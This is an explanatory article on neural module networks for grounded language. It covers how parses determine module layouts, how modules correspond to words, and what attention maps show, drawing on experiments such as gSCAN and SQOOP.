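# What the modules of a parse-structured grounded language network represent

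## Networks assembled from the parse of a sentence

A grounded language model is a computer model that links words to sensory input or to actions. For example, it may link "red" to regions of a photograph and "push" to particular movements of a robot. Engineers build these models to answer questions about images and to follow instructions. Nearly all recent ones are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

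A parse-structured network is assembled separately for each sentence, whereas most grounded language models put every sentence through the same network. A program selects from a stock of small trainable networks, called modules, and connects them according to the sentence's grammar. The selected modules and their connections make up the layout. Layouts differ between sentences but often share many modules. Designers of several such networks have argued that they are easier to understand than ordinary networks, because a person can look at one module, see which word it handles and find out what it has learned.

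One argument for modules is that sentences share parts. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues point out in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015) that "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?", so a module that finds dogs should work for both questions about dogs. Designers also hope for systematic generalisation, which means correctly handling new combinations of words that each appeared in training. A person who knows what "red" and "square" mean can understand "red square" without being taught the combination, but conventional networks often need to be taught it. When Ruis, Andreas and colleagues tested a conventional network in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), it carried out nearly 98 per cent of ordinary commands but under a quarter of those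 whose target was a red square, an object that had appeared in training but never as a target.

### One command, three parses

A parse divides a sentence into words and phrases and shows the relations between them, usually as a tree. A word or phrase that forms one unit in the parse is called a constituent. Linguists draw the tree in more than one way, and *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) compares three of them on the command "Pull the red circle hesitantly".

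A constituency parse groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. In "pull the red circle hesitantly", the words "the", "red" and "circle" form a noun phrase (NP), which joins "pull" and "hesitantly" in a verb phrase (VP) at the top of the tree. The words are the leaves of the tree, and the NP and VP are also nodes, though neither stands for a single word.

A dependency parse links words directly to one another, without phrase nodes. "Pull" is at the top, "circle" and "hesitantly" depend on it, and "the" and "red" depend on "circle".

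A semantic parse represents a sentence's meaning and can leave out words that add nothing to it. For this command it keeps four nodes, which can be written as nested functions: hesitantly(pull(red(circle))). Read from the inside out, this means take the circles, keep the red one, pull it, and do so hesitantly. "Hesitantly" is now at the top, with "pull" underneath it.

So the same five words can give a tree of seven, five or four nodes, depending on the parse. The choice of parse might be a matter of taste or theory in linguistics, but the tree determines how the modules of a parse-structured network are connected, so each parse produces a different network.

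In *Deep compositional robotic planners that follow natural language commands*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) also built a simpler version of their network, which switches on the modules for the words in the sentence without using a parse tree. They note that this version has fundamental difficulty telling "Grab the black toy from the box" from "Grab the toy from the black box". The two commands contain the same words, and only the parse shows whether "black" describes the toy or the box.

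### Operation modules

The first of the two families of module discussed here comes from visual question answering, in which a system answers a question in ordinary language about an image. In 2015 Andreas and colleagues proposed answering each question with a network of operation modules. Each module carries out a general step, such as finding or counting, and a word specifies what to look for. The field has since moved largely to models pretrained on large amounts of images and text, which Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) survey in *Visual Question Answering*.

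The design has five types of module. An *attend* module takes the image and produces an attention map, a set of weights that determines how much each region of the image counts in the next step. A *re-attend* module turns one map into another, for instance by shifting the weight upwards. A *combine* module merges two maps. A *classify* module takes the image and a map and returns a label such as a colour. A *measure* module returns a label from a map alone, which suits questions about whether something exists or how many there are. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout has one attend module for "red" and another for "circle". A re-attend module for "above" moves the weight from the circles to the area over them, a combine module keeps what that area shares with the red shapes, and a measure module checks whether anything is left.

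The grammar of the question determines the network's layout. A standard dependency parser analyses the question, and hand-written rules reduce the result to a short expression, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck). Each leaf of the expression becomes an attend module. Each node in the middle becomes re-attend or combine, depending on its number of inputs. The top node becomes measure for a yes/no question and classify for any other.

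The designers thus specify the parser, the rules and the internal form of each type of module. Training then sets the weights using only the right answer to each question about each image. This is end-task supervision, which means training on the final answer or action alone, with no labels for what each module should output. Andreas and colleagues stress that the names of individual modules are "a notational convenience". Nobody programs the module for "cat" to recognise cats, and before training it is no more suited to recognising cats than couches. It can only acquire that ability as the system learns to answer questions. The full system also contains a separate recurrent network that processes the whole question and makes its own prediction. The final answer is a weighted blend of this prediction and the modules' prediction, so some of it may not come from the modules.

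A year later, in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) used training to determine part of the layout as well. The parser now supplies only the pieces for a few candidate layouts, and a small scoring network learns which to prefer. Because choosing a layout is an all-or-nothing step, ordinary training cannot pass corrections through it. The system instead uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which it samples a layout, tries it, and makes that choice more or less likely depending on how good the answer was. The modules also changed. They include *find*, *relate*, *describe* and *exists*, and the word is given to the module as a learned list of numbers. "What cities are in Georgia?" becomes a *find* for "city" and a *relate* for "in", applied to Georgia, joined by *and*. This *and* always multiplies the maps it receives, whereas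 the corresponding module in the 2015 version had to learn its behaviour from the answers.

### Word modules

Kuo, Katz and Barbu instead give each word its own module, a word module, so "red" and "square" do not share a "find" operation. Each word module is a small recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one moment to the next. The idea first appeared in the robot planner of Kuo and colleagues, where the assembled network guides a search through a robot's possible movements. The later version, which they published in final form in 2021, controls an agent that moves from cell to cell on a grid. Operation modules also have some weights specific to each word, so the difference is partly one of degree, but most of what a word module contains belongs to that word alone.

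Kuo and colleagues illustrate the design with the command "Push the small blue cylinder". The constituency parser returns a verb phrase made up of "push" and a noun phrase containing the remaining words. The program fetches a module for each of "cylinder", "blue", "small" and "push", adds modules for the phrase nodes NP and VP, and connects every node to its parent in the tree. Information flows only from the leaves to the root.

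At the first time step, a shared image-processing network converts the grid into a set of features for each cell, and every module receives these features. The only other input to the modules at the leaves is their own state. Each computes an attention map, which is a set of weights, one per grid cell, that sum to one. If training works as intended, the "cylinder" module puts its weight on cells that hold cylinders and the "blue" module on cells that hold blue things. The NP module then uses each of the three maps from below to weight the grid features, so that cells with little weight hardly count. It combines the result with its own state to compute a new map, ideally concentrated on the single small blue cylinder. The VP module receives that map along with the map from "push".

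VP is the root of this tree. Like every other module, it computes a map and uses it to update its state, but it also has a final layer that decodes the state into a probability for each action available to the agent. After the agent acts and the grid changes slightly, the network runs again with the same wiring, and each module starts with its state from the previous step. The state keeps track of progress. For example, a heavy object needs two pushes to move one cell, and a network without memory could not distinguish the first push from the second.

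With a semantic parse, the network for a command of this kind becomes a chain. Each adjective's module receives the map from the module below and can narrow that map further. The module for the verb or adverb at the top is the root, and the network turns its state into an action.

Kuo and colleagues deliberately restricted the modules to exchanging only attention maps. A module's state is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, so two modules that never appeared together in training might have developed states that are useless to each other. A map over grid cells is a common format. Opposites such as "small" and "large" share one module with two map outputs, and an extra term in the training discourages the two maps from putting weight on the same cells.

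A good deal is in place before training begins. For constituency and dependency parses Kuo and colleagues use ready-made English parsers. Their semantic parser is a rewriting of the very grammar that generated the test commands, which is a more generous gift. The parse settles which modules take part and how they connect, the restriction to maps is built in, and the pairs of synonyms and antonyms come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Training then has pairs of a command and the sequence of actions that carries it out. At each time step the procedure compares the predicted action with the correct one and adjusts all the modules at once. It has no information about which cell "red" refers to, or about what the module reserved for "red" ought to output. The pairing of module and word, which is the simplest case of module-to-constituent correspondence, is therefore fixed by design, while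 the meaning has to be learned. (Other designs learn the pairing as well.)

### The gSCAN test

The word-module networks are tested on gSCAN, or grounded SCAN, which Ruis and colleagues published in 2020. In its predecessor, SCAN, a network had to translate commands such as "walk left" into strings of action symbols, with no world in which the actions took place. In gSCAN every command comes with a 6-by-6 grid that contains an agent and several objects, which are circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The agent receives the objects as a table of properties for each cell, so the test involves no real vision.

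Ruis and colleagues generate the commands from a small grammar. A command tells the agent to walk to, push or pull an object, names the object by shape and optionally by colour and size, and may end in an adverb. Each adverb specifies a fixed routine. An agent that moves "hesitantly" pauses after each step, and one that moves "cautiously" looks both ways first. An agent that moves "while spinning" makes a full turn at each cell, and one that moves "while zigzagging" alternates horizontal and vertical moves. Size words are relative, so the same circle can be small on one grid and big on another. The agent's six actions are walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. An attempt is correct only if the entire sequence of actions is right.

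Most of the test consists of conditions that withhold something particular from training. Five of them matter for the experiments on modules.

| Condition | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| A, random | The same commands, with other arrangements of the grid | Familiar commands, new arrangements |
| B, yellow squares | Yellow squares are targets, but the command never mentions their colour ("the small square") | The command names the colour ("the yellow square") |
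| C, red squares | Red squares stand on the grid but are never the target | A red square is the target |
| D, novel direction | The target lies in any direction from the agent except south-west | The target lies to the south-west |
| H, adverb to verb | "While spinning" and "pull" each occur in more than 65,000 examples, never together | The agent must pull while spinning |

The remaining conditions cover relative size, object weight, an adverb learned from a few examples, and action sequences longer than any in training. For the longer sequences, the grid is enlarged to 12 by 12.

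gSCAN commands are simple, and in one respect too simple for a test of networks that depend on a parse. *ReaSCAN* (2021), which presents a later benchmark, points out that one can scramble the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" and still recover the only command they could form. The trouble with the black toy and the black box never comes up. A good score on gSCAN can show that a model recombines word meanings, but hardly that it needed the sentence's structure to do so. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), which examined how much of the benchmark general-purpose models can already solve, added a harder task with spatial relations between objects.

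### Two claims of interpretability

Kuo, Katz and Barbu make two claims about what a person can see in a network of word modules. They make both in the robot-planner paper and restate them in the gSCAN paper.

The network's connections copy the parse, so a reader can see how the program has broken down the sentence and where the parser has made a mistake. Andreas and colleagues found such mistakes when they read through parses by hand. Their parser had reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), when the question called for is(people, work). A reader can see, without running the network, that a layout built from that parse has no module for "work".

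The other claim is that the attention maps show what the words refer to. Since the modules communicate only through these maps, a person can plot any module's map at any time step and see where its weight lies. The published code, *compositional gscan*, includes a routine that saves the maps. Kuo and colleagues write that if an agent picks up the wrong object because the words for the intended object put their weight on the wrong part of the grid, the maps will show the error. They also suggest comparing a module's maps from successive stages of training to find out whether it has learned its word's meaning and what it still confuses.

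The wiring is set before training, so an untrained network for "Push the small blue cylinder" has the same structure as a trained one. The contents of the maps depend on what the modules have learned.

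## Which module handles which word or phrase

Module-to-constituent correspondence is the relation between a module and the word or phrase it handles. Someone who calls part of a network "the 'blue' module" may be making two claims. The first, about use, is that the program includes the module whenever "blue" occurs in a command. The second, about meaning, is that the module's weights have come to pick out blue things.

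A module can be used for a word before it represents the word's meaning. The first time a word appears in the training commands, Kuo and colleagues' program creates a module for it with random weights. The program then uses the "blue" module whenever a command contains "blue", although at first that module is no better at finding blue things than any other. Kuo and colleagues also show maps from successive points in training for the command "Walk to a small cylinder while spinning". The earliest maps are uniform or random. The "cylinder" module is the first to pick out the right shape. The "small" module takes longer, and at one stage it finds the smaller cylinders but still gets their order of size wrong.

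Designers have assigned words to modules using a fixed list, a parse tree or learned attention over the words, so identifying which module is used for which word is not always simple.

### Assignment by a fixed list

In the simplest designs, the program looks up each word in a list and fetches its module. The list need not be one-to-one. For a large set of questions about photographs, the 2015 system of Andreas and colleagues combined 1,995 word-specific modules into 66,549 different layouts. Its parser first reduced words to their dictionary forms and dropped function words, so "what type of cakes were they?" and "what type of cake is it?" both became type(cake), and no module handled the plural or the tense. Losing the plural can affect the answer. "What is flying?" and "what are flying?" both became what(fly), though the answers should be "kite" and "kites" respectively. The system also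 had a separate recurrent network that processed the whole question, partly to recover such differences.

When a command contains an unknown word, the robot planner of Kuo and colleagues replaces it with a known word that is close to it in WordNet. The known word's module then handles a word it was not trained on.

### Assignment by a parse tree

In *Learning to Assemble Neural Module Tree Networks for Visual Grounding*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use a parser to determine where the modules go, and training to determine which type of module to use at some of those places. The task, visual grounding, is to find the region of an image described by a phrase such as "a pink umbrella carried by a girl in pink boots". The network scores each region in a given set of candidates.

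A dependency parser turns the phrase into a tree with one node per word, and the program removes determiners and punctuation. Each remaining node gets one of three modules:

- *Single* goes on every leaf and on the root. It scores each region against the language at its node and adds the scores from the nodes below.
- *Sum* adds up the scores from the nodes below. It has no weights to train.
- *Comp* handles relations. It uses the scores so far to form a weighted average of the regions, which stands for the supporting object (here, the girl), and then scores each region on how well it fits the stated relation to that object.

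The program chooses between Sum and Comp only at the nodes between the leaves and the root. A small trained layer scores each module based on the node's word, its grammatical labels and its surroundings in the tree, and the program uses the module with the higher score. Ordinary training cannot pass corrections through this all-or-nothing choice, as was also true of the 2016 system of Andreas and colleagues.

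Liu and colleagues get round this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. Write $a$ for the pair of numbers and $g$ for random noise drawn from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. When the network computes its scores, it makes a hard choice:

$$z = \text{onehot}\big(\arg\max(\log a + g)\big)$$

Here $z$ is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so exactly one module acts at the node. When the training procedure works out its corrections, it pretends that the choice had been a soft one:

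$$\tilde{z} = \text{softmax}\big((\log a + g)/\tau\big)$$

Softmax converts the two numbers into positive shares that sum to one. A small change in $a$ now makes a small change in $\tilde{z}$, so training can adjust $a$. The temperature $\tau$, which Liu and colleagues set to 1, controls how close the shares are to 0 and 1. The program adds the noise only during training, to make the network use both modules.

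The trained network mostly assigned Sum to nouns and adjectives and Comp to verbs and prepositions, roughly as a linguist would have done by hand. Liu and colleagues tested a hand-written rule of this kind, which assigned Comp to two grammatical labels (adjectival clauses and prepositional modifiers) and Sum to everything else. The network was more accurate with the learned assignment than with the rule on every test set, by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points.

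It is harder to say which words a node handles. Single and Comp modules work from an average of word vectors:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \in N_t} \alpha_i e_i$$

Here $N_t$ contains node $t$ and everything below it, $e_i$ is the vector for word $i$ with its grammatical labels, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are learned. A Comp module at "carried" can therefore draw on "girl" and "boots" as well. Liu and colleagues chose this average to reduce the harm from parser errors, since a word that the parser has attached to the wrong node can still contribute at nodes higher up. As a result, the module is less closely connected to its word. A Sum module is barely connected to its word, because its formula has no language input. If "horse" is in the middle of a tree and gets a Sum module, that node only adds up the scores from below, and "horse" affects the result only indirectly, through the choice of modules and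 the averages at other nodes. A diagram that labels this node "Sum: horse" would show the tree correctly but could mislead readers about what the node computes.

### Assignment by attention over the words

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, did without a parser once training was over. They objected that general-purpose parsers need hand-written rules before they suit questions about images, and that the rules often fail to give a valid layout. In their End-to-End Module Networks, a recurrent network processes the question and produces the layout one module at a time. With each module $m$ it also produces a set of weights over the words of the question, and the module receives the weighted average:

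$$x^{(m)} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i^{(m)} w_i$$

$T$ is the number of words, $w_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th word and the weights $\alpha_i^{(m)}$ sum to one. Putting all the weight on one word would amount to a fixed assignment, but the weights can also spread over several words, and they differ from question to question. The network uses the same *find* module for every target, so each word corresponds to a step in the computation rather than to its own module.

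Hu and colleagues give an example from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids with long machine-written questions. One *find* step gave weight to both "metallic red thing" and "right". A linguist would assign "right" to the following step, which looks to the right of the red thing. Hu and colleagues suggest that the *find* step used the word to concentrate on the left half of the image, because a later step would look to the right of whatever it found. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on a single example and they did not test it. Given the same layouts, the network with soft weights answered 78.9 per cent of CLEVR questions correctly, against 72.1 per cent for the older design with one hard-coded word per module.

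A year later Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, made the choice of module soft as well. In this design, Stack-NMN, all nine modules run at every step, and the network averages their results according to a set of module weights. A controller computes a vector $u$ from the question and from the text it used at the previous step. One small network turns $u$ into the module weights. The word weights for step $t$ come from $u$ too:

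$$cv_{t,s} = \text{softmax}\big(W_3(u \odot h_s)\big), \qquad c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{S} cv_{t,s}\, h_s$$

$S$ is the number of words and $h_s$ is the vector for word $s$. $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, $W_3$ is a trained row of weights that reduces the product to one score per word, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The result $c_t$ determines what the modules look for. The vectors $h_s$ come from a recurrent network that runs over the question in both directions, so the vector for "red" contains some information about neighbouring words, and other words may influence $c_t$ even when "red" has all the weight.

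On average, the network puts nearly all the weight at each step on one module, so a step can usually be attributed to a single module, although the soft choice allows a blend of all nine. Hu and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the module weights, which is 0 when one module has all the weight and about 2.2 when nine modules share it equally. The average was 0.082 when they trained the network without showing it any correct layouts, and they equate this with more than 98 per cent of the weight on one module. The average fell to 0.000075 when the network had layouts to imitate.

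Hu and colleagues also tried giving the top module all the weight at test time. Accuracy on CLEVR dropped by less than four percentage points, to 90.0 per cent for the network trained without layouts and 94.8 per cent for the one trained with them. They conclude that the network works much like one that chooses a single module at each step. That seems right for most steps, but an average can hide a few where the choice is split, and the drop in accuracy means that the weight on the other modules affected some answers. The entropy also measures only the choice of module, so a step can put nearly all its module weight on *find* while its word weights are spread across half the question.

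A layout can be sharp and look sensible without showing how the network actually solves the problem. The results of a user study led Hu and colleagues to suspect that this may happen when a network is trained to imitate expert layouts.

### The SQOOP experiment

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it matters which words go to which module. Its test, SQOOP, pairs small images of five scattered letters and digits with yes/no questions of the form X R Y, where X and Y are characters and R is a relation. For example, "A left-of B" asks whether there is an A to the left of a B. There are 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above, below), which makes 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both X and Y are always in the image, and the other characters are chosen so that a network cannot find the answer by checking only X or only Y.

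The training questions leave out most pairs. For each X, the experimenters chose $k$ characters to serve as Y. In the hardest version $k$ is 1, so A might appear on the left-hand side only with B. The network then trains on 144 questions and has to answer the other 4,896. Every version uses about a million training examples, so the versions differ in how many pairs are included in training but hardly in the amount of training.

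Bahdanau and colleagues built their module networks from three copies of one general-purpose module. The copies differ only in the words they receive, and a matrix of weights specifies this. In the fixed version, the experimenters set the matrix by hand:

| | X | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Module 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They then connected the modules in different ways without changing this matrix. In the tree layout, modules 1 and 2 each take the image as input, and module 3 takes both of their outputs. This layout is meant to let modules 1 and 2 learn to locate characters while module 3 learns to compare positions regardless of which characters are there. In the chain layout, module 1 takes the image, module 2 takes module 1's output, and module 3 takes module 2's output.

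The tree was nearly perfect even when $k$ was 1. The chain did barely better than guessing, and it failed badly even when $k$ was 18. It could learn the task when the training questions included every pair, so its problem was generalizing to new pairs. Five chain networks trained on the hardest version gave test answers that hardly agreed, which suggests that their answers to new pairs were close to random. A third layout, a chain in which every module also receives the image, performed better than the plain chain but worse than the tree, and about as well as general-purpose networks.

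The chain networks clearly show that a module can handle the right word without learning a meaning that transfers. Module 2 handled Y in every question by construction, but its input was always the output of module 1, and in the hardest version each X had appeared with only one Y. One plausible explanation is that module 2 learned something that worked only for that pairing.

Bahdanau and colleagues next let training choose the layout by adjusting the probability of a tree rather than a chain. The result depended heavily on the starting probability. With one type of module and $k$ = 1, networks that started with a 10 per cent probability of a tree ended at zero, with 47.5 per cent errors, while those that started at 50 per cent ended at 94 per cent, with 0.8 per cent errors. With another type of module, networks that started at 50 per cent stayed near it and still made only 1.6 per cent errors.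 When the researchers ran the two layouts of these networks separately, the tree was right about 99 per cent of the time and the chain about 60 per cent. The average of the two usually still favoured the right answer, but with less confidence. These networks were wired half as a tree and half as a chain, although nearly all their ability on new pairs came from the tree.

The last of these experiments used a tree layout and learned the matrix from random starting values. End-to-End Module Networks use the same method, except that here a single matrix serves for every question, because all SQOOP questions have the same form. The table gives the average error rate, in percent, and its standard deviation over at least ten training runs, next to the results for MAC, a network without separate modules.

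| Partners for each X ($k$) | Learned assignment | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.19 ± 16.02 | 13.67 ± 9.97 |
| 2 | 2.82 ± 8.18 | 9.21 ± 4.31 |
| 18 | 0.16 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.74 |

At $k$ = 2, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect and one had a 26 per cent error rate, so the average is misleading. At $k$ = 1, the learned version did far worse than the fixed one, though both had the same modules and the same tree.

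The learned matrices were often blurred. In a typical successful run, module 3 put its weight on R alone, and modules 1 and 2 preferred different characters but also kept a good deal of weight on R. To relate the blur to the errors, Bahdanau and colleagues defined a measure of attention quality:

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X,Y\}} \; \max_{k \in \{1,2\}} \; \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1 - \alpha_{k,R}}$$

Here $k$ is the module number, and $\alpha_{k,w}$ is the weight of word $w$ in that module. Dividing by the combined weight on X and Y removes the effect of any weight on R. The formula takes the highest resulting value across the modules for X and for Y, and $\kappa$ is the lower of the two. For example, if module 1 has weights of 0.5 on X, 0.4 on R and 0.1 on Y, and module 2 has the same weights with X and Y swapped, $\kappa$ is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The hand-set matrix scores 1, and a matrix in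 which both modules give Y zero weight scores 0.

With one partner per character, the networks that handled new pairs well were those with high $\kappa$. With two partners, many networks did well with $\kappa$ around 0.6, which means that at least one character never had more than about 60 per cent of any module's character weight. So the clean assignment was necessary only when the training data were sparsest, and with two partners a network could answer correctly without a clear division of words between modules. $\kappa$ excludes R, so even a perfect score does not mean that a module received only one word.

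*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), by Hudson and Manning, presents MAC as an alternative to module networks, which have to choose both the modules and how to join them. MAC applies a single cell repeatedly with the same weights, and soft attention determines which words of the question count at each step. On the hardest version of SQOOP, three of 15 MAC runs had an error rate of only about 0.5 per cent. MAC's design does not assign steps to words, but a stable correspondence formed in the runs that generalised. In those runs, Bahdanau and colleagues found one unit (their name for a step) that focused strongly on X in every question and another that focused strongly on Y.

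Bahdanau and colleagues then tried to reproduce the success by forcing the first half of the units to attend to X and the second half to Y, but this version did worse than the successful runs. In MAC, a fixed unit for each character accompanied good generalisation, but imposing one was not enough to produce it. They guess that the word attention has to develop together with the attention to the image.

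### Phrases, shared modules and split words

Even with a fixed list, "one word, one module" needs some qualification, partly because a module's output often describes a whole phrase. Kuo and colleagues show the maps for "Walk to a small yellow circle while spinning" in a network built from a semantic parse. The "circle" module puts weight on all the circles. The "small" module receives that map and keeps the small ones, and the "yellow" module then narrows the result to the small yellow circle. Its map leaves out yellow squares and large yellow circles. The module with the weights for "yellow" therefore outputs a map for the whole phrase "small yellow circle". To see what "yellow" contributed, a person has to compare that module's input and output maps.

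Which module handles a word or phrase depends on the parse. In a network built from a constituency parse, the map for "yellow" should show everything yellow, because the noun-phrase module narrows it down to what the whole phrase describes. That module doesn't correspond to a particular word and is used for noun phrases in general.

Some words, such as "small" and "large", share a module, on the reasoning that judging whether something is small takes much the same computation as judging whether it is large. Kuo and colleagues also include the synonyms and antonyms of each word's synonyms and antonyms, so more than two words can share a module. The module has two outputs, and the word in the command determines which one goes on to the rest of the network. Kuo and colleagues also combine the two outputs into a map of relative size. The module as a whole corresponds to a scale, and only the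 output corresponds to a word. Altering the shared part of the module to find out what it does for "small" would therefore also change how the network handles "large".

Other words have several modules. In networks built from dependency or constituency parses, Kuo and colleagues create a separate module for each number of arguments a word can take, meaning the number of nodes directly below it in the tree. In the dependency parse of "pull the circle", only "the" depends on "circle", while in "pull the red circle", both "the" and "red" do. The two commands therefore use different modules for "circle". Each module has its own weights, and what is learned in one is not available to the other, so neither contains everything the network has learned about the word.

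### The same modules joined differently

Knowing which module handles each word may not be enough to determine what a command means, because the meaning also depends on how the modules connect. The commands about the black toy and the black box use the same word modules, and their networks differ only in whether "black" connects to "toy" or to "box". Connections also matter for verbs that take several arguments. For "give", the thing given and the recipient must each go into the same slot every time, or the network would confuse them.

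Kuo and colleagues measured how much the connections between modules help their robot planner. In the version without connections, no module receives another's output. Each word's module separately predicts where the robot should move next, and the planner uses all the predictions together. The training set had 6,099 commands with at most four concepts, and the test used new commands on new and harder maps. The table shows the share of commands that the robot carried out.

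| Test commands | Modules connected by the parse | Modules without connections |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Five or six concepts | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The connected version succeeded 18 per cent more often on the short commands and 39 per cent more often on the long ones, which fits the idea that structure matters more as commands grow longer. But the version without connections did slightly better (0.35 against 0.30) when the robot had to get through a push-button door, a task neither version had practised.

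The experiment supports the claim that the modules and the parse's connections together do more than the same modules working separately, but its figures do not show separately how well the network distinguishes a black toy from a black box. The test commands came from a general grammar, not from pairs that differ only in which word an adjective modifies. The version without connections also loses more than the correct attachment of "black", since none of its modules can narrow down what another has found. A sharper test would keep the connections but deliberately attach some of them to the wrong words.

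### What a parser error looks like

A parser error can appear in the network's diagram as a wrong connection, such as a line from "black" to "box" in the network for "Grab the black toy from the box". It can also appear as a missing module, like the one for "work" in the question about a work day. To notice either, a person has to know the correct reading of the sentence and look at that sentence's diagram.

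Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in their training set by hand and judged that the parser had correctly analysed 80 to 90 per cent of the questions about simple properties of objects. Parses of more complicated questions were more likely to include irrelevant words. The sample is small, but the pattern is a concern because the layout matters most for long questions.

A reader who finds an error in the diagram, such as a wrong attachment, cannot tell from the diagram whether it affected the final answer or choice of region. In the system of Andreas and colleagues, the separate network that processes the whole question can compensate for a bad layout. In the tree networks of Liu and colleagues, averaging can also reduce the effect of an error, and their results suggest that it does. An earlier grounding network's score on one benchmark fell from 85.65 to 80.20 per cent when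 an external parser supplied its analysis of the language. The tree network scored 85.65 per cent even though it also relies on an external parser.

A correct diagram of which module handles which word can also leave a network's failure unexplained. Every chain network in the SQOOP experiment had its words in the right modules, so checking the assignment would not have revealed a problem.

Errors are also harder to identify when the network produces its own layouts. Hu and colleagues first trained their End-to-End network to imitate expert layouts, then let it search for others, and its accuracy on CLEVR rose from 78.9 to 83.7 per cent. In one of their examples, the new layout adds a *filter* module that removes the attention from an empty part of the scene before the final comparison, and the answer changes from wrong to right. Someone who checked the new layout against the old one would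 have marked the added module as a mistake.

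## What a module's attention map shows

To find out what a module has learned about its word, a person has to look at what the module computes, because a diagram of the network shows only which word each module handles. In the word-module networks of Kuo and colleagues, the attention map is the easiest part of that computation to read, because each of its numbers belongs to a known cell of the grid.

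### How a word module computes its map

At each time step a word module first computes a map and then uses that map to update its state. Kuo and colleagues write the two operations as follows:

$$att_t^w = \text{softmax}\big(\text{MLP}(h_{t-1}^w,\; obs_t \odot att_t^{c_1},\; \ldots,\; obs_t \odot att_t^{c_n})\big)$$

$$o_t^w,\; h_t^w = \text{RNN}^w\big(obs_t \odot att_t^w,\; h_{t-1}^w\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

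- $w$ is the word, $t$ is the time step, and $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the module's children, which are the modules directly below it in the tree.
- $obs_t$ is the set of grid features from the shared image-processing network at time $t$, with 50 numbers for each cell.
- $att_t^{c_1}$ is the first child's attention map, with one weight per cell.
- $\odot$ here multiplies all the features of a cell by that cell's weight, so a cell with a weight near 0 contributes almost nothing.
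- $h_{t-1}^w$ is the module's state from the previous step. The recurrent network has two layers, each with a state of 20 numbers.
- MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network without memory. It reduces the weighted features and the state to the same size, combines them and produces one score per cell.
- Softmax turns the scores into the weights of the module's own map, $att_t^w$.
- $\text{RNN}^w$ is the word's recurrent network. From the features, weighted by the new map, and the old state it computes an output $o_t^w$ and a new state $h_t^w$.

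Only $att_t^w$ goes on to the module's parent.

The old state is one of the inputs to these equations, so a map can change from one step to the next even if nothing on the grid has moved. The features of a cell also describe its surroundings, because the image-processing network computes them from a 7-by-7 window. On a 6-by-6 grid, the window around a central cell covers every cell. If a map puts all its weight on a yellow circle, the module takes its features from that cell, but those features may also contain information about a red square two cells away.

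The first equation leaves unclear how a leaf uses the observation. A leaf has no children, so every term with $obs_t$ drops out and only the state remains. Taken literally, this means that the "circle" module's first map would have the same weights for every grid. Kuo and colleagues evidently intend leaves to use the observation, since their diagram connects it to every node and they write in their paper on the robot planner that leaves receive the current observation and their own state. The natural reading is that a leaf uses the features at full strength, as if it had a child whose map was 1 everywhere. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) specifies this for a related network that answers questions about CLEVR scenes, in which the first module in the chain receives a map of ones.

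### The published maps

In the published maps for "Walk to a small yellow circle while spinning", the modules for "circle", "small" and "yellow" narrow the attention step by step to the target. Kuo and colleagues also print maps for "walk" and "while spinning", but explain only the three words that describe the object. The example shows that the modules can learn to filter in this way, but it covers only one command on one grid, and Kuo and colleagues do not report how often the maps are this clear.

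A further picture shows the order of the circles by size. Kuo and colleagues produce it by combining the two outputs of the module that "small" and "large" share. For each cell, they calculate:

$$\frac{-att_{\text{Small}} + att_{\text{Large}}}{2}$$

Cells where "large" has more weight get positive values and appear lighter, and cells where "small" has more weight get negative values.

This picture depends on the extra training term that keeps the two maps apart. Kuo and colleagues describe the term as the negative Hausdorff distance. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets of points are, so minimising its negative pushes the sets apart. For maps with graded weights, they explain, this minimises the sum of the products of the two maps:

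$$\sum_i att_{\text{Small},i} \; att_{\text{Large},i}$$

Here $i$ runs over the cells. If both maps put 0.5 on each of the same two circles, the sum is 0.5. If the map for "small" puts all its weight on one circle and the map for "large" puts all its weight on the other, the sum is 0. Kuo and colleagues rejected the simpler rule that each map should be the negation of the other. An object that is not small isn't necessarily large, because it may be irrelevant to the command.

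The term does not teach the module what "small" means. Its value stays the same if the two maps are swapped, so the module has to learn which end of the scale is which from the commands and actions. Two maps that both miss the circles also satisfy the term if they miss in different cells.

Kuo and colleagues write that the combined map reveals the absolute scale of object sizes, but it seems safer to read it as an ordering. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if the scores rise evenly with size and only circles get weight, circles of sizes 1 and 2 produce the same values as circles of sizes 3 and 4. A medium-sized circle may also get equal weight from both maps, which gives it a value of 0, the same as an empty cell. Half of the combined map also comes from the "large" output, which the network does not pass on when the command contains "small".

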